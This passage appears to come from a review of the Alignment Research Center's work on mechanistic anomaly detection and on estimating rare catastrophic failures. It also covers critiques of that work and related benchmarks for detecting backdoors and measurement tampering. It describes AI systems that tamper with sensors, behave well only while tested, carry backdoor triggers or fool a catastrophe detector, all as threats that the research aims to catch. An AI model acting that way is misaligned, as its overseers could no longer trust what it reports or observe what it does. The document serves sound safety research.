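One possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the vault stops the thief, both sensors show a safe diamond because the diamond is there. A thief who tampers with both sensors has to fake both readings. Developers could therefore look for explanations of why the two readings agree. An explanation would have to account for nearly all the agreement in training and for each reading separately in the new scene.

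A successful defence is not flagged, because it affects both sensors by keeping the diamond safe, which is the usual reason they agree. If the sensors have been tampered with, an explanation can account for each reading without accounting for their agreement, so the developers would flag the scene. ARC thought this approach looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation but set it aside until it had a better account of explanations in general.

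### Experiments on anomalies

Christiano thought anomaly detection was a better subject for experiments than ELK, because hard versions of it already arise in existing models. In *backdoor detection*, for instance, an attacker trains a network to behave normally except when its input contains a secret trigger. The defender sees a suspicious input and has to decide whether the backdoor caused the output. The task becomes much harder if the defender has to choose a method before the attacker designs the backdoor.

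Christiano also proposed a toy problem in the Game of Life, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) on a 100 by 100 grid. In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The task is to detect when two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart. Christiano expected ordinary training to solve such problems, because nothing about them makes a human simulator easier to learn. A solution that worked by comparing reasons would be more interesting because it might carry over to harder cases.

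Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, built four text datasets for a similar task in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred, and a language model learns to predict them. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Redwood's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

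*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly or make systematic mistakes depending on whose name appears in the prompt. The researchers trained detectors on the models' internal features to flag test cases that differed substantially from the training cases, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the two kinds of case very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Even the successes are hard to interpret, because a detector could flag a case based on the different name in the prompt without detecting that the model had computed its answer differently.

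### Whether anyone can find the explanations

The plan has three parts: define an explanation, find explanations for the behaviour that matters, and check whether they cover a new case. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls finding explanations the main technical risk, because it has no simple argument that the search is feasible. Christiano was still hopeful in 2022, because in the cases where ARC's search methods failed, gradient descent might also be unable to learn the direct translator from correct labels. Those cases might therefore defeat any approach to ELK.

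David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its agenda. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) focuses on *empirical regularities*, which are facts a model has picked up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and its weights contain no deeper explanation. An explanation has to include some facts like this without further analysis. But if it also includes "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" without further analysis, it can't be used to detect a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

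ARC planned to let an automated search decide, within a limited computing budget, which facts to explain and which to accept without explanation. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the right balance. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deep explanations might spend its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and run out before it reaches any deception.

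Matolcsi also worries about explanations that appeal to goals. We expect food in the shops because we trust competent people to stock the shelves, even if we don't know how they do it. Similarly, we can expect the cameras to show a diamond because a competent AI has that goal. This explanation holds whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended the critique to readers on ARC's behalf. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, one ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the question of empirical regularities, then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied at greater length in 2026. ARC no longer accepts any unexplained facts about pure computation. For example, if losing a queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to win, an explanation should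 predict that figure more accurately than playing the same number of games would.

The explanation may leave only facts about outside data unexplained, and the search should prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer has to choose which behaviour to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network. On goals, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that if an AI builds a second AI, nothing guarantees that the second one is safe.

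The reply draws a clearer line than ARC had in 2025, but it makes the search for explanations even more ambitious. The researcher acknowledged this and said ARC would soon find out if the search fails.

### From anomalies to rare failures

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) describes the more concrete goal of estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Its probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, so random testing would need about 10<sup>18</sup> trials to find an example. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million trials in total. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

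ARC's *matching sampling principle* holds that such estimates can always do at least as well as random testing. Let *M*<sub>θ</sub> be a network with parameters *θ*, *c* a randomly chosen question about it, and *x* a random input. The average of 1/*ε*² random outputs has an expected squared error of *ε*² times the variance of the output. The principle states that, given a suitable explanation *π* no longer than a fixed multiple of *θ*, an estimator *G* can do at least as well on average in about the same time:

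$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The random question prevents *π* from simply recording one answer. *G* must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If the output is 1 on a hundred tested inputs and *G* has found no reason for this, it may count only those hundred. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In a more useful version of the principle, an algorithm finds *π* while the network trains, using at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed for training.

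The plan also needs a catastrophe detector. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, much as the vault's AI fools people who judge by the video. ARC thinks its wider research can deal with this, but better estimates of rare failures don't by themselves elicit what a model knows.

So far, most of the results concern networks or problems with random parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) reports methods that far outperform random sampling on simple, wide, untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the methods to problems such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. None of those problems has learned parameters, so they require no explanation *π*. The hard part of the plan is finding the structure that training adds.

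ARC also hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a property that AI systems could search for. The squared error of random sampling falls in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* samples, so its sum over all *n* grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors have a finite sum. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample just as ARC was about to publish. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

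The work had taken about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal question. They consider the result only a small setback for the matching sampling principle itself.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now a side project within this work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists it as an optional ingredient. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still expects explanations to help developers define training goals by the causes of what they observe, but has not worked on this much recently because ARC first has to find explanations. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals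 before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

### Whether methods must survive the worst case

Critics of ARC's game object that a method only has to work on real models and real people. One reader asked why ARC describes human thought as a Bayes net when people don't think that way. ARC's researchers replied, as they had about neural networks, that the test case only has to be possible. They added that the builder may propose strategies that use abilities people have and Bayes nets lack. They knew of no messier picture of human thought that would make the problem easier.

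That answers the worry that the test case is too easy, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) may still reject methods that would have worked. ARC concedes on its website that its approach may miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. Other research groups have moved towards methods that work on current systems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving safety problems directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that could help within 6 to 18 months.

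Christiano now defends ARC's work mainly as a backup. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Otherwise, they could work in principle, though developers might still apply them badly. On this view, the critics are probably right about which methods will suffice, but a backup is still worth having because nobody can tell in advance. In a November 2026 interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

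ARC's advice for a developer short of time, to heed an alarm from any of a varied set of reporters, also departs from the rules of its game. Suppose each of ten reporters has a 30% chance of noticing a given trick. If their failures are independent, at least one notices it about 97% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, the chance stays at 30%. ARC therefore recommends varying the reporters as much as possible:

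- **Penalties:** some reporters would train with a penalty on late variables, and others with different mixtures of specificity, complexity and speed penalties, along with the strongest available consistency checks.
- **Labels:** some would learn from a small, extremely careful dataset, and others from riskier data designed to make human simulation difficult. Different people would label the data, so that they make different mistakes.
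- **Secrecy:** some of the data would be new to the predictor, so that it is less sure what the human evaluators can detect.

More reporters also mean more false alarms. If each one wrongly rejects 1% of safe actions, ten independent reporters together wrongly reject nearly 10%. ARC thought this mixture could plausibly work when the predictor only does inference in unfamiliar concepts, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to learn or plan internally.
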